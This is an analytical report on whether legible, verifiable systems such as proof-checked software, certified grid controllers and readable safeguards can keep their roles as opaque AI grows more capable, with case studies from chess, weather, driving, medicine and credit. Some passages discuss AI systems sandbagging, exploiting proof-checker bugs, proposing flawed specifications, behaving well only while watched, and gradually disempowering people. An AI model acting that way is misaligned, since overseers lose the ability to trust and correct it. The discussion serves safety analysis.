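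A much larger result followed in November 2026. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof for the core cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal. The proofs reach down to the instructions the processor carries out. CompCert, a verified program that translates source code into machine code, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. At that rate, three million lines would take 180 person-years. AI systems may write longer proofs than people do, so the labor saved could be less than that, but it is probably still very large.

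Dalrymple expects ARIA and AI companies to benefit each other. The companies need hard tasks for training their models, and a proof checker is difficult to cheat because a program has to be right in every case, not only the cases tested. If companies train their models on ARIA's tools, the next models will be better at using those tools.

Verified software may still lose to unverified software even as proofs get cheaper. The AI systems that make proofs cheaper also make unverified software cheaper, and a developer still saves money by skipping the proof. Verified software can also lack features or speed. Researchers have verified a reference version of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, but ARIA says that matching the performance and features of commercial versions is an open problem.

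The volume of code provides a stronger commercial argument. Ammann points out that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that people's ability to check it has not kept up. A company that cannot review its own code by hand may be willing to pay for proofs even if a rival is not.

The opaque AI author cannot get a false proof past a sound checker, but it could still work badly on purpose or suggest a specification with a gap it could exploit. Ammann accepts that how much these systems can help people still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

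### What a proof leaves out

A proof can only show that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, describes how a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This guarantee is useful, but a program that copied every file without making it smaller would also satisfy it. Similarly, a firewall that blocked all traffic would meet a specification that only required it to keep out intruders, but it would also cut the operators off from their own grid.

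Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) notes that the proofs cover only the security properties the team specified, which is the usual limit of such proofs. An attack that violates none of those properties could still succeed. ARIA therefore plans to have its projects work in eight-week cycles, with an independent team spending one week of each cycle trying to break what the others have built.

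The model of the world can also omit something important. In the invented grid, the certificate assumes that no disturbance exceeds 0.05 hertz. If a large power station failed, the frequency could drop by 0.4 hertz, from 49.85 to 49.45, which is below the permitted minimum. The proof would still be valid, but only for a grid where such failures never happen.

Software is easier to model than a grid because people designed it, which may be another good reason for ARIA to start there. It is still hard to verify, because a proof about source code does not cover mistakes that a compiler introduces when translating it, or flaws in the processor that runs it. ARIA notes that the official descriptions of processors' instructions are often prose documents hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that come to light only when two manufacturers interpret them differently. Each layer that researchers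 verify removes some of the need to assume that the compiler and processor work correctly, as the Signal proofs did by going down to machine instructions.

Some attacks don't depend on faulty code. ARIA's case for verification excludes staff who give away passwords, misconfigured systems, tampering by suppliers, and information leaked physically, such as through a chip's power consumption. ARIA estimates that the kinds of attack verification could prevent account for only 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

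Dalrymple set stricter conditions for physical systems. He wanted early demonstrations in fields that scientists already understood and could measure well, and where small errors in the starting data would not ruin a prediction. Grid balancing may meet these conditions on an ordinary day, but it is much harder to model how millions of people will use electricity during a war or an unprecedented storm, when a reliable controller matters most.

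### Proofs that nobody can read

The hybrid's output is legible in the sense that people can check it, but they may not be able to follow it. One person reading the three million lines of the Signal proofs at ten seconds a line, 40 hours a week, would need about four years to finish.

An even longer proof appeared in the same month. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading the proof at the same speed would take more than 22 years.

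This hardly matters for some purposes. A grid operator wants to know that the firewall works, and can rely on the checker without understanding the proof. But people do need to read the specification and the assumptions. Ammann says that as AI does more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on these parts, and her programme is funding tools to help people write and question them. The Riemann hypothesis is an easy case, because its statement is short and mathematicians have studied it for more than 160 years. But a specification for a new firewall may be long, and perhaps only a few people will have examined it closely.

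An unreadable proof is a bigger problem when the software has to change. If engineers alter the firewall to support a new protocol, they need a new proof, and there may be nobody who understands the old one well enough to adapt it. They will then have to ask an opaque AI system for another. The operator can still check each new version without trusting the system that wrote it, but depends on that system for maintenance.

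Proofs can become shorter. A 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof, which would take about five weeks to read, appeared five days after the first. Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his computer checks confirmed it. Utilities could ask for concise proofs too, but they would have to pay for the extra work, and a short proof can still be very hard to understand.

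This approach also depends on the proof checker being correct. If the checker has a bug, an AI system that searches hard enough may find an invalid proof that the checker accepts. This can happen without any bad intention, since training rewards whatever gets accepted. ARIA expects AI to put far more pressure on proof checkers than people ever did, and includes verified checkers among the components it would like to fund. A checker can be small, and the same one works for every proof in its language, so it is practical to examine it very closely.

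### Running infrastructure

Much of the work of running infrastructure has to meet a fixed standard. A pump has to stay within its pressure limits, and a circuit breaker has to open when the current is too high. Legible systems already do much of this work. Many industrial controllers run programs written in ladder logic, a simple language that looks like a wiring diagram and that engineers can read line by line.

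In December 2025, nine cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, led by CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies say that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

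The agencies' main objection to using language models is their unreliability. A model can invent plausible but false information, and an operator who acts on it might damage equipment or hurt someone. The agencies treat opacity as a separate problem, which makes errors harder to diagnose and audits harder to carry out. This distinction matters for legible systems because the main objection to language models will weaken if they become reliable enough, even if nobody understands them any better.

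CISA and ASD’s ACSC do not ask operators to avoid AI altogether. They describe small predictive models working close to the equipment, for instance to detect a failing generator, while language models usually help with business tasks, perhaps using data copied out of the control network. They advise operators to:

- consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI
- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved
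- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

They also encourage operators to try interpretable models where possible, but consider it unresolved whether today's tools for explaining AI are good enough for this setting. This is guidance, separate from operators' legal duties.

The fallback could weaken over time. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. A power company could keep its old controls, as the guidance recommends, and after ten years have nobody on the night shift who knows how to use them.

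Grid balancing is only partly a fixed-standard role. Frequency must stay within set limits, but reducing the cost of balancing is open-ended because every improvement saves money. According to *ARIA SAGEflex*, a research project on flexible electricity use, the International Energy Agency's 3DEN initiative estimates that smart flexibility could save $270 billion in network strengthening costs worldwide by 2040. Groups of controllers that learn by trial and error could coordinate this flexibility, but they lack safety guarantees, so grid operators have not adopted them.

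Operators' reluctance gives verified systems an opportunity, much as Riggs Smith hoped. The gatekeeper would suit this job well because it separates finding savings from keeping the frequency within its limits. An opaque controller could do the first, and the certificate and backup controller could do the second. There would then be no need to replace the legible safeguards when a better opaque controller arrived, as long as they did not reject too many of its money-saving changes. Each rejection loses a possible saving, however, so an operator under pressure to cut bills may want wider limits.

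### Defending infrastructure

Defending infrastructure means competing with attackers, who have improved quickly. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*, 2026).

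AI's ability to find flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders. ARIA cites one Claude model that found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and another that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Ammann thinks better bug-finding helps the two sides about equally, but defenders then need time to repair what they find. A grid operator may have to wait months for a chance to shut a system down and update it, and an attacker can use the flaw in the meantime.

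Formal verification could remove part of this contest. If a firewall has no flaws of a certain kind, a more capable attacker gains nothing by looking for them. The defender then has a fixed standard to meet, as in an oversight game where skill levels off, and a legible component can meet it however much opaque AI improves.

There is good evidence that this can work on real machines. From 2012 to 2017, the American defence research agency DARPA ran HACMS, a programme that built verified flight-control software for vehicles including a manned helicopter. Expert attackers failed to break the software. In August 2026, the verification company Proofcraft completed the proof that the seL4 kernel keeps programs isolated from each other on AArch64, a common type of processor (Proofcraft, 2026). If the proof's stated assumptions hold, an attacker who takes over a minor program on such a machine cannot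 use it to reach a critical one.

These are small, selected pieces of software, while a power company runs thousands of ordinary programs that nobody will verify soon. The company also has to detect intruders, work out what they did and remove them, often within hours. Nobody can completely specify that work in advance because it depends on what the intruder tries next, and a legible system a few years behind the leading AI systems would be a poor choice for it.

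For this part of the job, defenders are turning to capable opaque models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which ARIA cites as its source for the OpenBSD flaw, aims to secure critical software using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. Governments are also funding AI cyber defence. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) quotes a British minister who said the country must not rely entirely on technology built overseas. His concern was who controls the technology, not whether anyone can understand it.

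Developers could help defenders by giving them new models before anyone else. The advantage might not last long. The National Cyber Security Centre found attackers using cheap open models and illicitly resold access to commercial ones, and ARIA has stopped assuming that dangerous models will stay out of public hands. A head start of a few months would be enough to repair many flaws in a web browser, but perhaps not in a substation.

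The centre's report also described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Much of that practice is simple, such as installing updates and limiting who can log in. This is better news for legible systems because, at least for now, a utility can stop most attacks without matching the attacker's AI.

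Using opaque AI agents to defend infrastructure is risky because an agent that can repair a control network can also damage it. ARIA suggests containing such agents with verified software. Each agent would receive unforgeable permissions for particular files, tools and network connections, and a proof would show that it could not act without them. ARIA assumes an attacker may take over the agent, so the software does not rely on the agent behaving well.

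This kind of containment is easier than judging the agent's plans, because the containment software only has to check whether the agent holds the right permission, while an overseer has to understand what the agent is trying to do. Checking permissions is a fixed-standard role, so a small, legible program can do it for an agent of any ability. The remaining danger is that the agent can do harm within its permissions. For example, an agent permitted to open a circuit breaker can open it at the wrong moment, so someone still has to decide whether to let it.

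## Where errors are costly, have opaque systems replaced legible ones?

Several fields have already had to choose between a legible system and an opaque one that did the job better, or seemed likely to. Chess programmers removed the legible part of their best engine. Europe's main weather centre runs both kinds of system, and some developers of self-driving cars have built legible parts into opaque driving systems. Lenders use opaque models but still have to give reasons when they refuse someone. In medicine, opaque systems have mostly taken on work that people, not legible machines, were doing.

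### Chess engines

Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human player, used to judge positions with a formula its programmers had written by hand. The formula added up points for features a player would recognise, such as an extra pawn or a well-protected king, so a programmer could see why the engine preferred one position to another. In 2020, the volunteers who develop Stockfish added a small neural network to judge most positions instead. They reported that in games against the previous version, the new one won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. In early 2024, they released a version without the hand-written formula.

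Replacing the formula was easy because no law applies to chess engines, a bad evaluation loses a game at most, and developers can play thousands of test games overnight to see whether a change helps. The first networks still depended on the formula, since they learned from positions that the old engine had scored. Later networks learned largely from the games of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself, so the developers no longer needed the formula to train them.

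### Weather forecasting

The established legible system in weather forecasting is a simulation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body serving 35 countries, runs one called the Integrated Forecasting System, which divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the equations of physics to calculate how wind, temperature and moisture in each box will change. Its world model is legible because a meteorologist can find the rule for how sea ice weakens waves and rewrite it. However, nobody could follow every calculation in a forecast, and some of the rules are rough approximations of things smaller than a box, such as thunderstorms.

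The opaque alternative is ECMWF's own Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), a neural network. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, then repeats the step to forecast later times. ECMWF put a first version into daily use in February 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). An ensemble version, which makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of what might happen, followed in July. ECMWF (2025) reported that the ensemble version improved on physics-based models by up to 20% on measures such as surface temperature. In a presentation to users the next year, ECMWF (2026) compared the improvement to ten years of research and development.

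The learned system also uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. The legible system's disadvantage is therefore as large as the highest estimate for sparse transformers, although this comparison excludes the energy used to train the network and prepare its starting data. The physics-based ensemble still forecasts in finer detail. In 2025 its grid boxes were 9 km across, compared with 31 km for the learned ensemble.

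Forecasts matter most when the weather is extreme, and researchers have disagreed about whether learned or physics-based models are better then. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the answer depends heavily on how forecasts are scored. It compared three learned models with ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do best when the scoring included only occasions when a record was broken. But that method ignores false alarms, so it rewards models that predict extreme weather too often.

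Learned models generally did better on measures that included false alarms, and one of those measures weights false alarms more heavily than misses. If the record is 35°C, a miss (forecasting 34°C on a day that reaches 36°C) gets 1 penalty point, while a false alarm (forecasting 36°C on a day that reaches 34°C) gets 3. The learned models were penalised mostly for missing records and the physics-based model mostly for false alarms, so which scored better could depend on the measure. A city that opens cooling centres when it expects a heatwave might reasonably prefer a few false alarms to a missed heatwave.

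Comparing ensembles is fairer, because both systems then give probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned ensembles from Google with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the better learned ensemble beat the physics-based one by 24% on a standard score for predicting whether a record would be broken. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the learned ensembles.

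A simple statistical correction to the physics-based forecasts, of a type weather services already use, reduced the share of records missed to 9–16%. But three days ahead, it also predicted about 39% more records than occurred, and it scored worse overall than the learned ensembles. This is strong evidence about heat, though it comes from a single year. The evidence about wind is less clear. According to figures cited in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), ECMWF's learned ensemble forecast wind speed better in the tropics and the north but worse in the south.

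Despite these results, ECMWF cannot retire its physics-based system, because AIFS, its machine-learned model, depends on it. Every forecast starts from an "analysis", an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. Observations from satellites, aircraft and weather stations leave large gaps, which ECMWF fills by combining the observations with a short physics-based forecast. AIFS starts from this analysis, and *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that such models also learn mostly from a long archive of past analyses.

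An upgrade in May 2026 showed how tight this dependence is. ECMWF improved its physics-based system, which made the analysis more accurate, but the existing AIFS made worse forecasts from the better data because it had learned the peculiarities of the old analysis. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining AIFS with five months of trial data from the new system restored most of its skill. Its errors in Arctic surface temperature were still up to 30% larger than before when measured against the analysis, but its Arctic forecasts were generally still better than the physics-based ones when measured against actual observations.

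ECMWF says in its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) that its objective is "not to replace physically based modelling" but to combine the strengths of physical models and machine learning. It is nevertheless trying to remove machine-learned forecasts' dependence on physical models. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype network that forecasts directly from the latest 30 hours of observations, without an analysis (an estimate of the atmosphere's current state made with a physical model). The prototype already runs every day and can produce a forecast within minutes of new observations arriving.

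Such a network has to cope with missing data and faulty instruments by itself. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that forecasts that depend on observations alone would be vulnerable to interruptions in the data and changes in the instruments. ECMWF agrees that standalone learned systems are not yet proven in daily operation. If one is proven, the centre will lose its most pressing reason to pay for a physics-based system, though it might still want one for detailed forecasts or as a backup.

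### Self-driving cars

Developers first built self-driving cars as chains of separate modules. One module finds objects in the sensor data, another predicts where they will go, a third plans a path, and the last steers and brakes. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces the industry's shift from this design to networks that turn sensor data directly into driving actions. In a modular car, engineers can inspect what each module passes to the next. After a near miss, they can check whether the car failed to detect a cyclist or detected her and planned badly. The modules themselves can still be opaque, and neural networks have long been used to detect objects.

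According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the company liked the modular approach because it was so much easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". Programmers would have to decide, for example, how far a car may cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room, and such questions are endless. So Tesla scrapped its old code and trained a network end to end. Wayve, a British company, also trains one network for the whole task, and argues that the network adapts more easily to new cities.

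Waymo, whose taxis had driven 200 million miles without a driver by August 2026, rejects this approach. Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of the cars' software, told Axios that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks, and that even the best AI models hallucinate (Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026)). In Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, a company spokesperson likewise said that "pure E2E models aren't enough" to guarantee safety at scale.

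But Waymo hasn't kept the old design either. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that engineers can train end to end, whose components pass each other long lists of numbers that people can't read. The model also produces a structured description of the scene, including objects and road features, that engineers can check. According to a summary of the design in Gravell's *Waymo AI*, a separate safety validator must approve the driving network's plans, and Gravell presumes this validator is not a learned system. If he is right, a fairly simple, legible component can overrule an opaque network, much as a certificate or a backup controller would limit an opaque controller on a power grid.

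Other companies have chosen similar mixtures. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) presents its design as a structured middle path between separate modules and a single network. Mobileye's *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry* argues that end-to-end systems are hard to interpret, validate or modify, and that separate layers tend to fit regulators' requirements better. Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims. Understanding AI argues that people exaggerate the difference between Waymo and Tesla, which seems fair now that both train large networks end to end and disagree mainly about what to add to them.

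Nobody has measured the performance gap between the two designs. The companies use different sensors and drive in different places, and some of their cars have a person ready to take over. Safety records also take a long time to build up. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death, and a major software change would weaken the evidence from earlier miles. Minor crashes are more common and so provide evidence sooner, but they may not predict rare disasters well. Companies therefore have to choose a design before safety records can show which is safer, and this makes it more valuable to be able to see why a car did something.

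### Medicine

Doctors still make most medical diagnoses, and they are only partly legible. A radiologist can point to a suspicious shadow but may not be able to say exactly what made it look suspicious. Legible computer systems exist, such as the seizure score that Rudin helped to develop, but they usually rely on a person to recognise the signs they score.

Opaque systems can recognise the signs themselves, and some have done well in trials. Sweden's MASAI trial tested an AI image reader in breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists working with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for radiologists working in the usual way. Radiologists still made the decisions, but the AI reduced the number of readings they did by 44%, mainly because one radiologist, instead of two, read the scans it rated as low-risk.

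A diagnostic system can have a much larger advantage in simulated cases. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported a test in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians diagnosed cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians who could consult reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. In the version Microsoft described in 2025, a language model played a panel of doctors discussing the case in text, so some of its reasoning was readable even though the network was not. No patient's health depended on the answers, and real patients may describe their symptoms badly or leave before the tests come back.

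If an opaque system is more accurate, choosing a legible one may lead to more deaths. The philosopher Alex John London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to expect benefits that make up for the lost accuracy. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain it.

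Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. Studies have found that people often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, and do so more when they cannot understand it. Experts are especially prone to this. A slightly less accurate system that doctors understood might therefore do more good than a more accurate one they ignored. They also doubt that highlighting part of a scan after the system has made its diagnosis would solve the problem, because it gives a doctor who disagrees little reason to change her mind.

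This argument depends on how much of the opaque system's improvement a legible one could provide. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, a legible system in 86% and an opaque one in 90%. The legible system then provides six of the opaque system's ten points of improvement. Assume also that doctors always follow the legible system, and that they ignore the opaque one at random. The opaque system would then do more good only if doctors followed it more than 60% of the time. In Microsoft's hard cases, doctors scored 36% and the opaque system 83%. A legible system that was right half the time would provide 14 of those 47 points, so under the same assumptions the opaque system would do more good once doctors followed it more than about 30% of the time.

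Hatherley and colleagues also cite Rudin's view that legible models can often be just as accurate, which would make the dispute unnecessary. Where they are less accurate, the reply protects them only temporarily, because doctors may come to trust opaque systems as they get used to them, and patients may push them to. Hatherley and colleagues mention citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to favor explanation over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. The reply also doesn't apply when a hospital lets a system act without a doctor's approval.

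### Credit scoring

Credit scoring is the one case here in which the law has long required reasons. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require a lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific main reasons, or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The lender can't just say that the score was too low. The traditional tool is a scorecard, which gives an applicant points for things like income and a history of paying on time, so the lender can find the reasons by checking which items lost the applicant the most points.

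Opaque models have come into use anyway. *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* (de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso) describes machine-learning models such as XGBoost as the usual choice for credit scoring. XGBoost builds hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and adds up their results. A person can read any one tree but cannot follow all of them together. The article cites a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 75% of British financial firms used AI and 46% of those only partially understood it. The survey covered all uses of AI, many of them unrelated to lending.

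Lenders can use opaque models and still meet their duty to give reasons by calculating the reasons afterwards. A common method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Suppose a model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 10%. Knowing only this applicant's income would raise the estimate to 14%, knowing only their late payments would raise it to 18%, and knowing both raises it to 26%. Income adds four points if it is added first and eight if it is added second, for an average of six. Late payments add eight or 12 points, for an average of ten. The two averages add up to the full 16-point rise, and the lender can report late payments as the main reason.

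This produces a list of factors but doesn't explain how the model works. When there are many variables, the calculation is usually approximate. *Investing in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness* (2026) warns that such explanations can change when the input changes slightly, and that people can manipulate them. American law requires little more than a list, however. The official commentary on the regulation lets a lender name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The European Union has gone further by classifying credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI.

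Lenders can also make a model partly legible from the start. De Haro Rodríguez, Alonso and colleagues trained two XGBoost models on data from LendingClub, an American online lender. They left one unconstrained and forced the other to follow common-sense rules, for instance that a higher income must never increase the predicted risk. The constrained model was slightly less accurate, with a difference in the second decimal place. It relied on much the same variables and was easier to explain. But its predictions were closer to the average, so it was worse at picking out the safest and riskiest applicants, and it gave some people who later defaulted lower risk scores than the unconstrained model did.

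A small difference in accuracy can be worth a lot of money. If a lender makes a million loans of $10,000 each and a more accurate model prevents one default per thousand loans, it avoids 1,000 defaults on loans worth $10 million. That is probably why lenders accept opacity for so little extra accuracy. It is also why Rudin's result on credit data, where a transparent model did about as well as black boxes, matters commercially, since a lender that could get the same accuracy from a scorecard would have little reason to use anything else.

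Scorecards are still in use. In the LendingClub study, an applicant's FICO score, the standard American credit score, was among the most important variables in both XGBoost models. The newer models used the older score as an input, somewhat as AIFS uses a physics-based analysis to forecast weather. Lenders could do without the score more easily than AIFS could do without the analysis, though, because they could give a model the underlying credit records instead.

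### What decides between replacement and coexistence

| Field | Legible incumbent | Opaque challenger | Measured gap | Who chose, and under what rules | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Hand-written formula | Small neural network | At least ten pairs of games won for each one lost | Volunteer developers, no rules | Replaced |
| Weather | Physics-based simulation | AIFS and other learned models | Up to 20% on many measures, with about 1,000 times less energy | A public centre, with no duty to explain | Both in use |
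| Driving | Separate modules | Networks trained end to end | No like-for-like measurement | Companies, under safety regulation | Some pure networks, some mixtures |
| Medicine | Mostly doctors, some simple scores | Image readers and language models | 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women instead of 5.0; 83% right instead of 36% in simulated hard cases | Regulators, hospitals and doctors | Opaque systems advise, doctors usually decide |
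| Credit | Scorecards | XGBoost and similar models | Second decimal place, for a constrained model against an unconstrained one | Lenders, who must give reasons | Both in use, with reasons calculated afterwards |

Five cases chosen for their different outcomes can't establish a general rule, but they count against some simple ones, such as the rule that the size of the performance gap matters most. Lenders adopted machine learning for a tiny advantage, while ECMWF still runs a physics-based system even though learned models are clearly better at forecasting record heat. A performance gap seems to be enough to bring an opaque system into use, but whether the legible system is then retired depends on other factors.

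Legible systems have been best protected from replacement when opaque systems depend on them. If ECMWF switched off its physics-based system today, AIFS would have no analysis to start from tomorrow. But ordinary engineering can remove this dependence. That happened in chess once developers had a better source of training data, and ECMWF is trying to do it by making forecasts directly from observations. Similarly, a legible overseer or controller that an opaque system relied on for data would be safe in its role until somebody found another way to supply the data.

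Legible systems are also easier to keep in use where they can run alongside opaque ones. A forecaster can compare two forecasts and decide for herself, and ECMWF lets its users choose which of its products suit them. But where only one system can act, as in a car that can follow only one steering command, the legible system has to outperform the opaque one or be used for something else, such as checking the opaque system's plans.

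Opaque systems gain trust fastest where errors show quickly. Chess developers know by morning whether a new network is better, and weather forecasters know within days. A three-year loan may take three years to default, and a fatal flaw in a car may take hundreds of millions of miles to appear. When errors are slow to appear, people have more reason to ask how a system works, and the companies that want readable structure in their cars emphasize this.

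A good record is also reassuring only if the system can be expected to keep behaving the same way. That is a fair assumption for a network that forecasts temperatures, because it has no aims that could lead it to be accurate for years and then deceive people. Most of the opaque systems in these cases are similarly narrow, and nobody had reason to suspect that any of them had its own aims. But an opaque AI that oversees other systems or does alignment research might perform well because it knew people were tracking its performance. A long run of correct answers would then be much weaker evidence of its future behavior than it is for a weather model.

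The legal duty to give reasons led lenders to attach explanations to opaque models, and sometimes to constrain those models, but it did not stop lenders from using them. A law intended to reserve a role for legible systems would have to set requirements for the system itself, because a developer can nearly always produce a list of reasons afterwards.

The results across the three kinds of role are fairly discouraging for legible systems. In chess, a contested role, the legible formula lost completely. Opaque systems have also entered forecasting, diagnosis and lending, which are open-ended roles. Driving is partly open-ended, because a smoother or faster journey is always worth something, but not hitting people is close to a fixed standard, and Waymo's separate validator appears to handle that part.

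None of the five roles is purely fixed-standard, so together they probably make legible systems' prospects look worse than they are. Readable programs still open circuit breakers and keep pumps within their pressure limits, and nobody has had much reason to replace them. An operator who wants to keep a legible system in an open-ended role would probably do best to assign it the part of the job that has a fixed standard.

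## If legible systems keep their roles, could opaque systems still gain control elsewhere?

The third claim is that people would be safe if the first two claims were true. In that scenario, readable programs would open the circuit breakers, a guardrail that people can follow would check what AI agents propose, and nobody would replace either with something more capable. Opaque systems would do nearly everything else, including running warehouses, trading shares and drafting contracts.

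People can hand over work without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. By that test, a company that lets an opaque system set its prices has lost little as long as its managers can overrule the system. The third claim fails if opaque systems could permanently disempower people without entering a reserved role. The incomprehensible factory in the SmartVault report is one example of how this could happen, but people could also lose control in more ordinary ways.

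### Systems that act and systems that advise

A "tool AI" only provides information, and people decide what to do with it. The standard example is Google Maps, which scores and displays several routes for the driver to choose from. Some people hoped that even a very capable AI would be safe as a tool, since a person would have to approve everything. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later updated), the writer Gwern argues that tools would lose to agents in two ways.

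The first is economic. If a person takes up a share *h* of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Gwern's example is a trading program in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay. However fast the program becomes, the firm can trade at most twice as fast as it does now, which would be crippling against rivals without an overseer. The person's judgement may also stop improving the result enough to justify the delay. In "advanced chess", where people played with the help of engines, the human partner was at first an advantage. By about 2007, Gwern says, teams were increasingly winning because the human on the other team had made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse.

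Gwern's second argument is that agents learn better than tools. An agent can look for the examples it is least sure about, while a tool has to learn from whatever data it receives. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, first learned to predict people's moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also behave as a tool whenever acting doesn't help, so with enough training it should never do worse than one.

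The economic argument has held up well. AI companies now sell agents, and If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* says they do so because users want them and it makes business sense. The argument about learning has held up only partly. Language models got most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, which is how a tool learns, but developers later added learning by trial and error.

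The distinction between tools and agents differs from the one between legible and opaque systems, since a certified grid controller acts by itself and an opaque chatbot may only give advice. But Gwern's economic argument applies to any legible system whose purpose is to let a person check each decision before it takes effect. As opaque agents speed up the rest of the economy, those checks will take up a growing share of the total time. Even if the law protects the reserved role, businesses will have more and more reason to arrange their work so that less of it passes through that role. Gwern accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

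### Keeping a share of influence

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano examines the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one that does not share people's aims) could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources could use a similar strategy to gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, like money or computing power, so that people can decide later what to do with it.

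If the assumption is true, people don't have to stop every unaligned AI, because those who start with 99% of the world's resources can expect to keep about 99% of the influence. But they can copy a rival's strategy only if their own AI can carry it out about as well, so people who rely on less capable systems will lose influence for as long as the gap lasts.

How fast a group that relies on legible systems loses its share of resources depends on the growth rates. If it grows 20% a year, and a group that relies on opaque systems starts with equal resources and grows 30% a year, then after *t* years the first group's share of the total is 1 ÷ (1 + (1.3 ÷ 1.2)^*t*).

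| Years | Legible group's resources (start = 1) | Opaque group's resources (start = 1) | Legible group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 13.8 | 31% |
| 20 | 38 | 190 | 17% |
| 30 | 237 | 2,620 | 8% |

After 30 years, the first group is 237 times richer and has lost most of its influence. Its members can buy far more food and medicine than before, but the other group can outspend them eleven to one when both bid for land or computer chips.

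The example assumes that both growth rates stay constant for decades, that the groups don't trade or invest in each other, and that no taxes or laws limit what the richer group can do. The result also depends heavily on the size of the gap. If the legible group grew 29% a year, it would still have 44% of the total after 30 years.

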